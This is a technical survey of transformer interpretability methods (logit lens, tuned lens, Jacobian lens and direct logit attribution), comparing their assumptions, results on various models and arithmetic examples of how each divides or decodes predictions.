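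The 2020 post gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't behave like this. Residual connections carry earlier contributions forward, so the same directions tend to keep their meaning. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights, may also favour gradual change. A single weight of size 4 adds 16 to this penalty, while four weights of size 1 in four different layers add 4 in total, so a network that spreads its work over many layers incurs a smaller penalty.

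nostalgebraist did not test either explanation and saw that they fit the data imperfectly. If layers change the vector gradually, the readouts should resemble the input at first and slowly shift toward the output. But in GPT-2, the input token was no longer the top-ranked token after one layer.

Both reasons justify the same assumption, that an intermediate vector encodes tokens in the same directions as the final vector. Residual connections make this possible but do not ensure it, since only the final vector has to work with the unembedding.

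### Models where the readout fails

The assumption soon proved less reliable for GPT-Neo, a family of open models from 2021. nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from these models and tried a variant that passes each intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported that, on its example text, even this variant gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

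BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M failed differently. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. One would expect this from a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, if its early layers leave most of the embedding in place. Whatever the cause, a readout of "plasma" in a model that does this may reflect the current word instead of a prediction of the next one.

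Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the lens favours certain tokens regardless of context. They averaged each token's probability over many texts, for both the readout at a given layer and the final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other. They concluded that one can't interpret successive readouts as a rational agent's changing beliefs, because anyone who knew the bias could predict the direction of the next change.

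Such bias can arise when later layers make the same contribution on every prompt. Suppose the layers after layer 10 together lower the logit of "the" by 3 in every context. Training then doesn't penalize the first ten layers for leaving that logit 3 too high, because the later layers remove the excess. The lens at layer 10 omits this correction, so it makes "the" about 20 times too likely relative to other tokens. This error can occur even if each direction has the same meaning in every layer.

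The directions also change between layers. In Pythia-12B, two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the vectors from there on. After removing them, Belrose and colleagues still found that the typical directions of variation differed more between layers that were farther apart. They developed the tuned lens, which uses a separately trained correction for each layer, and got sensible predictions from GPT-Neo layers where the plain lens gives none. A layer that is unreadable with the plain lens may therefore still contain much information about the next token in another form.

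Experiments on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers, help separate two parts of the assumption. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) took prompts that the model completes with a country's capital and added the unembedding direction of a different capital to the residual stream at the last token. At layer 7 and above, this made the added capital the top prediction in at least 90% of cases, while adding random directions succeeded in at most 4%. So a vector that points in a token's unembedding direction at layer 7 still promotes that token at the final layer, at least when the added vector is as long as the original residual vector, which is a large change.

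The model itself may not store information in those directions so early. Zahedi and colleagues also gave it prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the logit lens typically ranked the state among its top five words only from layer 22. A corrected lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the final output, ranked it there from layer 7. From layer 7 to layer 21, information about the state was present but mostly not in the directions that the unembedding decodes.

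### What a readout can establish

If the lens ranks "Texas" first at some layer, a researcher might conclude that one can decode "Texas" from the vector there, that the model would output "Texas" if it stopped at that layer, or that later layers use "Texas" in their computation.

The readout is direct evidence that the word is decodable, but it needs a control for bias. Zahedi and colleagues checked whether a wrong state, such as California for Dallas, also scored highly at the city's token, and it never entered the top five. They used a similar control on questions that Gemma answered correctly after writing out its reasoning. The logit lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the prompt, before any reasoning, for 89% of questions that required one fact and 39% of those that required two. Searching every layer and token could produce accidental matches, but the same search ranked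 a plausible wrong answer first in at most 5% of cases, except on ordering puzzles. There, the right answer came first for only 7% of questions, less often than the wrong one.

Whether the model would output the word if it stopped there depends on what stopping means. Barez and colleagues describe the lens as revealing what the model would predict if computation ended at that layer. The real output can be written in terms of any intermediate state:

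$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L}(a_j+m_j)\Big)\Big).$$

The lens sets the sum to zero, so the readout is exactly the output of a shorter network made of the first $l$ layers followed by the original final normalization and unembedding. Nobody trained this shorter network. Training adjusted the first $l$ layers to work together with the later ones, including any correction the later layers make on every prompt. GPT-Neo cut off after layer 15 may produce nonsense, but this doesn't mean that the complete model has a nonsensical prediction halfway through. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) call the scores pseudo-logits and explicitly state the condition that nothing more is added to the residual stream.

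Finding "Texas" with the lens provides no evidence that later layers use the word. In a normal run, the model never multiplies an intermediate state by the unembedding. Each attention head and feed-forward layer applies its own input weights, which may respond weakly or not at all to the direction in which "Texas" is readable. The word can affect the output even if no later layer uses it, because its vector stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it.

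Only an intervention can show whether later layers use the word. Zahedi and colleagues intervened on the capital questions by replacing the state's component in a vector with one for a different state. When they did this to the city's token at layer 21, the model answered with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials. The logit lens typically doesn't show the state there until layer 22, so later layers were using information that the lens didn't yet reveal.

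At the last token, the logit lens does show the state, from about layer 25. The same edit at that token produced the new capital in at most 8% of trials. For the Dallas question, the edit made the model answer "California" instead of the new capital, "Sacramento", so the state name shown by the lens could influence the output without being used to find the capital. Zahedi and colleagues concluded that the model works out the capital from the state at the city's token. The evidence for this is good but narrow, since it comes from one model and 25 questions about US cities. A failed edit also can't rule out that the last token's vector holds the state in a second form that the edit didn't change.

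### How recent studies use the lens

Researchers still use the untrained lens in 2026, mostly to locate where a known answer becomes readable or disappears. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the word the prompt forbids has almost no probability through layer 21 of a 28-layer model. From layer 22 on, its probability keeps rising in runs where the model breaks the rule, while in runs where the model obeys, it peaks around layer 25 and then falls. Without the prohibition, the two groups of prompts look almost the same. Comparing groups at the same layer is a sound use of the lens because any constant bias affects both alike. The paper's remark that the model has not yet "decided" on a token in the early layers is harder to justify, since the lens may be unable to decode those layers.

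*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines models that miscount the letters in a word. It applies the lens twice per layer, before the attention sublayer and again before the feed-forward layer. If the correct count scores lower at one reading than at the previous one, the change became visible in the sublayer between them. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between writing systems, applies the lens only to the last ten layers because earlier readouts are poorly calibrated. This avoids overinterpreting noise, but we can't tell from the analysis when the choice began.

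Other studies use the lens to look for intermediate results instead of the next word. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that carry out reasoning steps in internal vectors without writing them down. It gives them chains of polynomial calculations and measures the probability that the lens assigns to the correct intermediate value. The plotted probability is an average over all layers, including any that the lens decodes badly, so a low average is only weak evidence that the intermediate value is missing.

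*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the lens on looped transformers, which send their vectors through the same layers several times. The method seems better suited to these models than to ordinary ones, because the same last layer produces the state after each pass. The paper still calls its readouts "representational rather than causal evidence".

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for non-experts that combines the lens with activation patching. In an early workshop, a philosophy student tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" on Llama-3.1-8B. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The readouts alone can't show whether "steward" had any part in producing the answer, so they aren't enough to conclude that the model suppressed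 a stereotype.

Patching can test such a guess, and its result does not always match the top readout. In one of the tool's demonstrations, the layer 20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower decodes to a list with "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. When Lincroft and colleagues inserted this vector at the same layer of a prompt asking for the Colosseum's city, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

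## Lenses that correct for changes of representation between layers

The logit lens gives poor readouts when a layer represents tokens in different directions from the last layer, or when later layers make the same correction on every prompt. Two newer lenses transform the intermediate vector before decoding it. The tuned lens, from 2023, learns this transformation from the model's predictions. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, calculates it from derivatives. Both can decode some layers where the logit lens returns nonsense, but a trained lens may also show a result that the model doesn't compute until later layers.

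### One trained map per layer

The logit lens replaces the contributions of all later layers with zero. Belrose and colleagues used a learned constant vector $b_l$ instead of zero and added a learned matrix $A_l$, which translates the directions used at layer $l$ into those used at the last layer:

$$q_l^{\mathrm{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big).$$

Each layer has its own affine map, which multiplies by a matrix $A_l$ and adds a constant $b_l$. The map is the same for all prompts and token positions. If later layers lower the logit of "the" by 3 in every context, $b_l$ can make the same correction. If a layer's vectors differ from the last layer's only by a rotation, $A_l$ can rotate them to match.

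To train the maps, Belrose and colleagues froze the model and minimized the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l^{\mathrm{tuned}})$ over ordinary text, where $p$ is the model's final distribution. Each $A_l$ started as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so training began from the plain logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million in total. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

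All layers share the model's own unembedding, which keeps the maps small. For the largest GPT-2, each $A_l$ has about 2.6 million entries. If each layer had a separate unembedding, each would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that newly learned unembeddings needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the tuned lens with the logit lens on the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model tested, using samples of 16.4 million tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity in all families. Perplexity falls as a lens gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow, and a uniform guess among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also had a much smaller bias toward certain tokens. Both lenses in that comparison ran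 the vector through the model's last layer before decoding it, so that layer doesn't explain the difference.

Some of this improvement was expected, because training directly minimizes the divergence from the final output. A constant vector alone can remove much of a bias that is the same in every context. The maps also worked outside the setting they were trained in, which is more informative. A map for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss. Maps trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, their divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of maps trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations there was no significant difference.

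The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens doesn't extend to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image positions of four vision-language models and compared how often each method's readouts were interpretable. The tuned lens's rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens's on one model and lower on the other three.

### A causal test of the tuned lens

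A trained lens can predict well from any feature that correlates with the output, even one the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues therefore removed the same information from the lens and from the model, one direction at a time, and compared the effects.

To remove a direction, they replaced each vector's component along it with the average component over many texts. Setting the component to zero would be a cruder test. If it always lies between 9 and 11, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and a zero would disrupt them even if the variation between 9 and 11 carried no information. With $r(h,v)$ for the vector after this replacement, the influence of direction $v$ on a function $f$ is

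$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big].$$

Belrose and colleagues took the tuned lens at one layer as $f$ and used an optimizer to find the direction with the greatest influence on the readout, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They call this procedure causal basis extraction. To measure each direction's influence on the model, they removed it from the model's residual stream at that layer, at every token position, ran the remaining layers, and computed the KL divergence between the original and changed outputs.

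At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both order the directions identically. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, however, which suggests that the model uses some information the lens ignores.

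A direction could still affect the lens and the model differently, for instance by favouring "dog" in the lens and "cat" in the model. In Pythia-160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced a vector's components along them with the components from another, randomly chosen text. They used a weighted cosine similarity to compare the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log-probabilities. The changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

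The test is good evidence, though from two small models, that the tuned lens doesn't depend on features irrelevant to the output. But it cannot show that the readout describes what a layer represents. Suppose one direction represents "Texas", later layers use it to find "Austin", and the tuned lens translates it directly into "Austin". Removing that direction would make "Austin" less likely in both the lens and the model, so the two effects would agree even though "Texas" never appeared in the readout.

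### Answers that appear too early

A tuned lens could learn such a shortcut because it is trained to match the output of the whole network. If vectors that represent "Texas" often lead to the output "Austin", a map that turns "Texas" into "Austin" has a lower loss than one that preserves "Texas". The lens would then read out "Austin" at a layer where the model has computed only "Texas".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. On a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars and then name its colour, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" appeared in the tuned lens at some layers, but at lower ranks. The comparison shows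 that the tuned lens can hide an intermediate result that another lens recovers, but it doesn't prove that "red" was absent at layer 38, since the J-lens could have missed it.

They also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. Its better predictions there came almost entirely from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt. An early readout can therefore score well by favouring generally likely tokens, without extracting anything more about the particular text. Weight decay may contribute to the near-identity matrices, because in the usual setup it pulls each matrix toward the identity.

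Belrose and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They trained the maps to match the model's own output probabilities instead of the correct next tokens, so that training wouldn't reward the maps for learning more than the model had learned. This prevents a lens from producing "Austin" if the model hasn't learned the answer. The answer can still appear several layers early, because the target probabilities are computed using every later layer.

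A better defence is that researchers sometimes want the early prediction itself. Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens readouts to detect prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. On five of nine multiple-choice tasks, their detectors separated these prompts from normal ones perfectly or almost perfectly in Pythia-12B. The same detectors usually did worse with logit-lens readouts. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model already computed the answer or the lens inferred it. However, a simpler method that used only vectors from the middle layer did as well or better on most tasks.

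The readouts also contain more than the eventual answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object and recorded the tuned-lens scores of "Yes" and "No" across the layers. Separate classifiers could use these scores to recover much about the image, including properties the question hadn't mentioned.

The objection matters more in studies of when a model reaches an answer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens for this reason in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, which studies models that have to combine a chain of family relations. They wanted to know how close each layer's vector is to a state that the output matrix can decode directly, not what the vector would become after further processing.

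The choice of lens doesn't always change the result. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can help explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts built from yes/no questions. It found no sign of a significant effect on its results, but it trained each lens only once and checked only some of the layers.

### Averaging derivatives instead of training on outputs

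Gurnee and colleagues calculate the J-lens by asking how a small change in an intermediate vector affects the final one. The answer is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one component of the final vector per unit of change in one component of the intermediate vector. A change at one token position can also affect later positions through attention, so they average over all pairs of a source position $t$ and an equal or later position $t'$, and over many prompts:

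$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad q_l^{\mathrm{J}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens if $J_l$ is the identity matrix. The standard J-lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Ordinary automatic differentiation needs one backward pass per component of the final vector, so a model of width 4,096 needs 4,096 passes per sequence, which software can run in batches. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the derivatives up to the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens.

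The J-lens, too, includes some of the later computation. In the linear example with $W_1 = 2$ and $W_2 = 3$, the residual stream is 3 after layer 1 and 12 after layer 2. A small change after layer 1 changes the final result by four times as much, once through the residual connection and three times through layer 2. Multiplying 3 by this derivative of 4 gives 12, the final result. In a purely linear model, the J-lens would therefore also skip to the output.

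The two methods can differ because a real model isn't linear. Suppose a component $x$ is 1 in texts about Texas and 0 in all others, and a later feed-forward layer raises the logit of "Austin" by 5 when $x$ passes 0.5. On either side of that threshold, the logit hardly changes with $x$. A regression line through these cases has a slope of 5, so a trained map would turn "Texas" into "Austin". The derivative at 0 and at 1 is close to zero, because a tiny change in $x$ doesn't reach the threshold. The average Jacobian so leaves out the step to "Austin", while the residual connection keeps "Texas" readable.

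In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work, argues that a regression captures everything that tends to follow when a concept is present. He argues that an infinitesimal change, by contrast, is too small to start the later processing that depends on nonlinearities.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the difference also depends on how the model's vectors are distributed. If $x$ followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, its density $\rho$ would satisfy $\rho'(x) = -(x-\mu)\rho(x)/s^2$. For a well-behaved function $f$, integration by parts then gives

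$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = -\int f(x)\,\rho'(x)\,dx = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)(x-\mu)]}{s^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(x),x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of a least-squares regression, and the same result holds for vectors. In the Texas example, a normally distributed $x$ would often fall near 0.5, where the derivative is very large, and the average derivative would equal the regression slope. The J-lens can avoid the shortcut there only because $x$ takes two values. The tuned lens isn't exactly this regression, since it minimizes KL divergence and predicts the output at one position. Still, the result shows that using derivatives alone doesn't guarantee that a readout excludes later computation.

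Yan and colleagues treat the gap between the average Jacobian and the regression as an error. They found a larger gap in the early layers of Qwen3-8B and offer this as a reason why the J-lens is unreliable there. If Nanda is right, part of this gap also keeps intermediate results visible.

They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or receive information from many earlier ones. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects improved the recovery of intermediate concepts.

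### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompts, including mental arithmetic, rhyming poetry and questions that require several facts. Each prompt led the model to use a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The researchers scored each lens by how highly it ranked this concept at that lens's best layer.

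The J-lens scored highest on all six kinds of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including the questions with several facts, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest. It recovered almost nothing when the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected of a method trained to predict the next token.

The ranking changed when the lenses were compared on how closely they matched the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the closest at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst, behind the logit lens through most of the network. So a lens can be good at predicting the output but bad at showing the steps toward it, or the reverse.

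The J-lens also did better in interventions. On questions that required several facts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction for either of the other lenses. In all three model sizes tested, swapping one concept for another changed the model's answer to match more often with J-lens directions than with the other lenses' directions.

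The inventors of the J-lens designed these comparisons, and the prompts test for what their method is meant to find. Nanda reproduced parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B and considers the J-lens a useful approximation, but he expects false positives and missed concepts. He also notes that a version restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from including later tokens rather than from correcting the change of representation. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the restricted version still gave better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers, an improvement that would mostly not show up in a score based on the best layer.

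Results on other models vary. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case for the J-lens, since the logit lens already works fairly well on it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used a prompt that asked for a sport to be thought of but not named. At one middle layer of one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly, and the J-lens mainly raised its probability.

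Work on Gemma-3-4B-it shows that the best lens for an intervention depends on the intervention's purpose. When Zahedi and colleagues edited the last token to make the model name a different capital, logit-lens directions worked reliably from layer 7, but J-lens directions did so only from layer 28. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, describe the logit lens and tuned lens as decoding tools with little use for interventions.

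The result reversed when they edited the country that the model had to reason from. They swapped one country for another at the country's token, for example "France" for "Japan" so that the model would answer "Tokyo". This worked for 73% of country pairs with J-lens directions at layer 20 and for 2% with logit-lens directions. The two lenses' directions for the same word were almost perpendicular in the early layers. Their average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8 and rose to 0.79 at layer 33. A logit-lens direction is the one the last layer uses to score a word, while a J-lens direction is the one that raises the word's score after the remaining layers have run.

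The averaging also makes the J-lens miss some information. When Zahedi and colleagues tried the same exchange on antonym and translation prompts, it succeeded in at most 1% of cases with J-lens directions. Copying the whole vector from a prompt with the other word succeeded in 80% to 88% of cases, so the vector did contain the information. Words with many dictionary senses ranked lower in early J-lens readouts, probably because their effect on later layers varies with context and partly averages out.

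The J-lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it may show "blackmail" only as "black". To cover words of several tokens, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" from the model's average vectors just before each of about 12,700 words. It decoded such words, but sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. They attribute this to the fact that both methods fit a linear predictor of the output. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another variant, the R-lens, which changes the rules for calculating derivatives. The change mainly affects which directions stand out in early layers and adds no new vocabulary.

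| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Every layer represents tokens as the last one does | One affine map per layer suits all prompts | An average of local derivatives describes the later layers well enough |
| Needs | Only the model | Text and training for each layer | Text and backward passes, but no training |
| Measures | What the model would output if later layers added nothing | An affine prediction of the final next-token distribution | Which tokens the vector tends to promote, now or later |

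## Direct logit attribution: dividing the final logit among layers

A lens decodes the running total partway through the model, whereas direct logit attribution (DLA) starts from the final total and divides a token's logit into one term for each vector in that sum. DLA measures what each vector adds to the final sum, so early layers don't have to represent tokens the way the last layer does. It requires only one run of the model and no training. The terms add up exactly to the logit if the final normalization is handled correctly, but their sizes depend on which token the answer is compared with, and they don't predict what would happen if a component were missing.

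### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

Let $y_k$ stand for any one of the vectors, including the embedding, that add up to the final residual stream $h_L$ of a pre-norm transformer. With RMSNorm as the final normalization, $g$ for its learned gain, $u_t$ for the unembedding row of token $t$ and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the logit is

$$z_t = u_t\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)=\frac{(g\odot u_t)\cdot h_L}{r(h_L)}=\sum_k\frac{(g\odot u_t)\cdot y_k}{r(h_L)}, \qquad r(h)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}.$$

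Here $r$ is the root mean square, and each term of the last sum is the DLA of one contribution to token $t$. Replacing $u_t$ with $u_a-u_b$ splits the logit difference between tokens $a$ and $b$ in the same way.

Many papers, including *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), omit the normalization from the expansion. Since $r$ is the same for all terms, omitting it preserves their proportions on a single prompt, as long as the unembedding already includes the gain. The terms' sizes are then hard to compare across prompts, because each prompt has its own $r$.

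### One scale for all the terms

The scale $r$ depends on the whole sum, so an attention output in layer 3 that makes the final vector longer or shorter also changes the score of every other contribution. There is no unique way to divide this joint effect among the layers. DLA avoids the problem by holding $r$ at the value it had in the run, which makes the formula linear, so the terms add up to the logit exactly.

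A one-layer model with a width of two shows the arithmetic. It has no learned gain and only two tokens, A and B, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The embedding is (1, 2), attention adds (2, 0) and the feed-forward layer adds (1, −1). The final vector is (4, 1), and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(16+1)/2}\approx 2.915$. Subtracting a contribution's second entry from its first and dividing by 2.915 gives its A-minus-B term. The last two columns give the running total and its logit-lens reading for comparison.

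| | Vector added | DLA, A minus B | Running total | Lens reading, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | −0.343 | (1, 2) | −0.632 |
| Attention | (2, 0) | +0.686 | (3, 2) | 0.392 |
| Feed-forward layer | (1, −1) | +0.686 | (4, 1) | 1.029 |
| Sum of terms | | 1.029 | | |

Normalizing each contribution by its own length would give the wrong total, because the three terms would become −0.632, 1.414 and 2, which add up to 2.782 instead of 1.029. Chughtai and colleagues write the DLA formula in their appendix with LayerNorm applied to each component's output, which would produce this error if taken literally. Elsewhere they treat LayerNorm as a scaling factor, and they note that the length of the accumulated residual stream varies between prompts and causes some variation in the results.

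Freezing the scale also means that a component's DLA can differ from the effect of deleting that component. In the example, the attention and feed-forward outputs have equal DLA, so subtracting either one from the total leaves 0.343. But if we delete the attention vector and normalize again, the final vector is (2, 1) and the difference is 0.632. If we delete the feed-forward vector instead, the final vector is (3, 2) and the difference is 0.392. Neither result matches the subtraction, and deleting the feed-forward vector has the larger effect. Here the mismatch comes only from normalizing again, but in a real model, later layers would also respond to the deletion.

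A contribution can have a DLA of zero and still change the prediction. Suppose another component adds (3, 3) to the final vector. This favours neither token, but the vector becomes longer, at (7, 4), and the logit difference falls from 1.029 to 0.526. Some neurons in real models act mainly by changing the scale, and DLA of a logit difference misses them.

### Why the logit lens divides the credit differently

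One could also try to measure a layer's share by how much the lens reading changes there. In the example, the reading rises by 1.02 at the attention step and by 0.64 at the feed-forward step, whereas DLA gives both the same value. The lens recomputes the scale after every step, so each change mixes the effect of the new vector with a rescaling of everything already in the sum. If $s_k$ is the A-minus-B score after step $k$ before normalization, and $r_k$ is the scale at that point, then

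$$\frac{s_k}{r_k}-\frac{s_{k-1}}{r_{k-1}}=\frac{s_k-s_{k-1}}{r_k}+s_{k-1}\left(\frac1{r_k}-\frac1{r_{k-1}}\right).$$

At the attention step, the new vector accounts for 0.784 of the change. The other 0.240 comes from rescaling, which shrinks the embedding's contribution toward B once the total has grown. At the feed-forward step, the new vector accounts for 0.686 and the rescaling for −0.049.

Changes in the lens reading also depend on the order of the additions. If the same two vectors had been added in reverse order, the feed-forward step would have raised the reading by 1.26 and the attention step by 0.40. The DLA terms would have been the same, because they depend on the final sum, not the intermediate ones. DLA is therefore better for dividing the final logit among layers, while the lens shows what the network would output if it stopped at that point.

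TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, provides both methods. Its code, listed in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), reuses the stored final scale for DLA and recomputes the normalization at every layer for the lens. The documentation gives an example of the lens with the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the" and a tiny eight-layer model trained on stories. The number of tokens that scored higher than "road" was 78 after layer 6, 387 after layer 7, and 6 after layer 8. The worse rank after layer 7 could mean that this layer lowered the logit of "road", or that it raised the logits of a few hundred other tokens by more. DLA would show the sign of the layer's contribution to the logit of "road".

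DLA terms add up as logits, not as probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, and two layers each raise the logit difference by 2. The answer's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one contribution and to 0.98 with both, so whichever layer comes second gets a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.38, although the two contributions are identical. *IG-Lens* (2026) proposes a method for dividing the total change in probability among a chosen sequence of layers. Each share measures how much more can be decoded at one chosen layer than at the previous chosen layer, so it depends on the order of the layers, as lens readings do.

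### Gains, centring and biases

The learned gain can change which contribution looks larger. If the gain in the two-token model were (1, 3), the second entry of every vector would count three times as much. The terms would become −1.715 for the embedding, 0.686 for attention and 1.372 for the feed-forward layer. The feed-forward output would then have twice the DLA of the attention output, although the vectors are the same. Software can multiply the gain into the unembedding once and reuse the combined matrix.

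LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean causes no difficulty, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can centre each contribution separately. For a feed-forward neuron with activation $c_i$ and value vector $v_i$, TransformerLens computes the term as

$$\frac{c_i}{r}\Big(v_i\cdot q-\bar v_i\sum_j q_j\Big),$$

where $q$ is the token direction including the gain, $\bar v_i$ is the mean of the value vector's entries, and $r$ is now the standard deviation of the final vector. For RMSNorm models, the code leaves out the second part of the bracket.

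Bias terms are constants that a layer adds on every prompt. The final LayerNorm also has one, its learned shift $b$, which adds the constant $u_t\cdot b$ to the logit of token $t$. Chen and colleagues drop all biases from attention and feed-forward layers because they carry no information about the input. That is reasonable for comparing how components respond to a prompt, but the remaining terms no longer add up to the model's actual logit. Listing the biases as a separate term keeps the sum complete. It should then match the actual logit, which gives a simple check for mistakes in the code.

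Some models apply another nonlinear function after the unembedding. The Gemma 4 models use a soft cap that compresses large logits. DLA can only divide the pre-cap score, so a contribution of 2 to that score may change the final logit by less than 2.

### Choosing the comparison

Like Chughtai and colleagues, Chen and colleagues subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary from the answer's logit, rather than comparing the answer with one rival. They explain that the result measures how much a component raises the answer's probability instead of its raw logit.

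That is only approximately right. For small changes $\Delta z$, the change in a token's log-probability is

$$\Delta\log p_t \approx \Delta z_t-\sum_u p_u\,\Delta z_u.$$

The average in this formula weights tokens by their current probability, whereas the vocabulary average weights all tokens equally, including tens of thousands that have almost no probability here. Suppose a head raises the logits of all country names by 2 and changes no others. Its centred DLA for "Italy" is almost 2, but if countries already have nearly all the probability, the head barely changes the probability of "Italy". Its contribution to the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" is zero.

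Neither comparison is right for every question. The TransformerLens documentation warns that choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult" and recommends also looking at a component's effect on all tokens.

### Heads, source tokens and neurons

Any contribution that is itself a sum can be split further by the same projection. An attention output splits into heads, and each head's output splits into the positions it attends to. If $\alpha_{h,s}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ on position $s$, $W_h$ is the head's combined value and output map, and $n_s$ is the normalized residual stream at that position, the head's term for token $t$ is

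$$\sum_s\frac{\alpha_{h,s}\,(g\odot u_t)\cdot(W_h n_s)}{r(h_L)}.$$

A feed-forward output splits into its sub-updates in the same way, so neuron $i$ contributes $c_i\,(g\odot u_t)\cdot v_i/r(h_L)$ to the logit. This is the earlier static score of its value vector, with the gain included, multiplied by the activation $c_i$ and divided by the frozen scale $r(h_L)$.

Splitting a head's contribution by source position can separate functions within the head. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Chughtai and colleagues examined a head in Pythia-2.8b that adds 1.43 to the logit of "basketball". About 0.40 of this comes from the tokens of the name and 1.03 from "plays the sport of". The words about sport raise "games" slightly more, by 1.08, but with the name's contribution included, the head raises "basketball" by 1.43 and "games" by 1.35.

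The same method works for grammar. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) reports that after "A report about the Impressionists", the smallest GPT-2 gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", although the nearest noun is plural. The paper also identifies individual neurons that consistently affect such differences. One raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", for example "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another does the opposite after "these" or "those".

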